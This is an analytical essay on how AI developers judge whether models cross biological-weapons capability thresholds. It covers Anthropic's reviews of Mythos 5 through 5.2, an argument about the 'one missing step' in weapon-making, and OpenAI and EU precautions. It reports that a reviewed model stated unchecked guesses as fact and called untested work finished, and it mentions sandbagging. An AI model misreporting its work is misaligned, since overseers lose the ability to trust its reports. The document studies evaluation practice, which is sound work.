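They also report an argument for version 3 that is directly relevant to null results. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare this. The same people ran the tests, interpreted them and would have been affected by a positive result. Version 3 weakens this incentive by attaching fewer consequences to a declaration, but this also means that a declaration does less to protect the public.

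### Mythos 5 and the threshold for new weapons

Version 3 kept two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which resembles the old CBRN-3, covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small number of trusted partners. In the *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, although the company could not be fully confident of this. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

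The strongest contrary evidence came from a crop-protection exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. In this exercise, access to Mythos 5 seemed to make up for the lack of specialist knowledge, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

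Mythos 5 also did well on tasks that used unpublished data, which it could not have memorised. Given measurements for some RNA sequences, it predicted the properties of others better than 90 percent of 57 skilled people had.

Anthropic weighed this against two weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model was good at recombining published ideas, but it seldom produced anything that experts considered new. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It often carried out plans in which it had identified a flaw, and it gave optimistic estimates until challenged. In a trial with five three-person teams, every team's plan for a catastrophic attack had at least one critical gap.

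Two more of Anthropic's reasons came from general experience. Models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and getting the best scientific work out of them takes expertise in both science and language models. The second reason is less persuasive for CB-2 than it would be for a lone novice, because CB-2 is about a well-resourced team that could hire both kinds of expert, as Anthropic had done for its exercise. Anthropic also expected that better scaffolds and prompts could probably reduce some of the model's weaknesses, such as invented citations. A weakness that a better scaffold might remove is poor evidence of a lasting limit, as the Naptime experiments showed for hacking.

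Anthropic could not test whether any of Mythos 5's biological designs would work. It placed the model near the border of CB-2 and thought it might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older model. The classifiers do not protect against theft, and Anthropic thought a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

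For automated research, the company stopped relying on old task scores and instead reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model for mistakes that a competent colleague would not make. In 41 cases the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or tested when it was not. In one case it monitored a software release and called it healthy after checking for only one kind of error.

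These records are better evidence than a survey because outsiders can see what went wrong. But they show how the model behaves in ordinary use, and ruling out a capability requires knowing the best the model could do. Anthropic gave no comparable count for its human staff, so readers cannot tell how unusual the error rates are. The company also argued that its models were improving steadily and that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. METR's tests were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

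### The reviews of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about CB-2. Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists. This time the two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

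Experts in biological and chemical defence also rated how much the model had helped them plan an attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant that the model's insights matched those of a world-leading expert, and no one has yet given any Claude model a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

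Anthropic found the same weaknesses as in Mythos 5 and two more. The model sometimes misreported the findings of published papers, and it planned experiments that ignored limits on space and staff. Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty", partly because the experts had mostly used an earlier version of the model without safety training. The weaknesses may have been more pronounced in that version, in which case the tests underestimated the released model.

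Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they objected that the decision depended mostly on the opinions of a few experts. The three chemists disagreed so widely that replacing one of them could change the result. The reviewers also suspected that an automated test had not brought out the model's full ability. In the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while each model had two hours of computing with tools and a million tokens. That many tokens cost about $50, much less than a specialist's time, and models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget.

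The reviewers' last objection was that no independent organisation had checked the biological and chemical assessment, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's post about the company's August report, makes the related criticism that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review and had not used it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

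In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed in another post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

### One missing step

Each time, Anthropic argued that a model fell short of CB-2 because of particular weaknesses. This form of argument is sound because, to replace the missing specialists, a model has to help with every step that needs them, from the design of a new agent to its testing, production and release. If it cannot do one of these steps, it has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI reasoned the same way in its inability argument for gpt-oss, which relied on the model's poor laboratory troubleshooting.

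Critics object that this makes it too easy to conclude that a model has not crossed CB-2. Showing that it has crossed requires evidence about every step, so doubt about a single step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Patent law has a similar rule that a document anticipates a claim only if it discloses every element.

A developer also cannot demonstrate the capability in full, because that would mean making a new biological weapon. With most capabilities, one success proves that the model has the capability, while absence is hard to show. Here no one can ethically produce that success, so all the evidence is partial, and a developer can always call it insufficient, even in good faith.

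Suppose that a new weapon takes five difficult steps and the testers think it 85 percent likely that the model can do each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all five is 0.85<sup>5</sup>, or 44 percent. The testers could then truthfully report that the model has probably not crossed the threshold, even though it can probably do any single step. The steps are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same general ability helps with all of them, so the chance of all five would be higher, up to 85 percent.

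A step that a model cannot do is reassuring only if nobody else can supply it. A model's weakness at having new ideas, for example, gives no protection against a team that already has a promising one. The claim that the model cannot do a step is also itself a null result, which better elicitation might overturn.

One proposal is to keep thresholds such as CB-2 as red lines but add intermediate warning levels below them. Each level would cover one obstacle to making a weapon and be based on something developers can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would announce in advance which safeguards each result would require. For example, it might promise to restrict biological research with a model once teams of non-specialists matched specialists. The crop exercise with Mythos 5 would have met that condition in June.

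Partial evidence would then count in favour of more safeguards, and a developer that added none would have to explain why. Anthropic did much the same informally when it restricted Fable 5 without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2. But it chose those safeguards after seeing the results, and it might have chosen differently under a tighter schedule or stronger competition.

Warning levels would still require judgement. Somebody has to choose the numbers, and a developer could revise them, as Anthropic did with the figure of 4.5 critical failures. Measurable tests also tend to saturate, as the automation tests did for Opus 4.6. Levels set too low would trigger restrictions on legitimate biologists using models that pose no real danger. But outsiders could check whether a model has reached a warning level more easily than whether it can replace a world-leading specialist.

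### OpenAI's precaution and the European code

OpenAI has also applied safeguards without proof that a model needs them. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

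A few weeks later OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below its High capability threshold. It could not have taken the same precaution with an open model, so treating gpt-oss as High would have meant not publishing the weights. A developer can release a model it controls without being sure that the capability is absent, but it needs a real argument for that absence before it publishes a model's weights.

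In the European Union, developers no longer choose all of these rules themselves. As Williams and Freund note, a code of practice details what the AI Act requires of general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to use up-to-date elicitation methods, guard against sandbagging, and match the skill and resources of people who might misuse the model. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin, partly in case their tests missed something. The code does not require them to prove that a capability is absent.

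It also expects independent evaluators to test the most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. This exception saves a developer from repeating expensive tests on every minor release, but if the first assessment missed a capability, the mistake can carry over to the later model.
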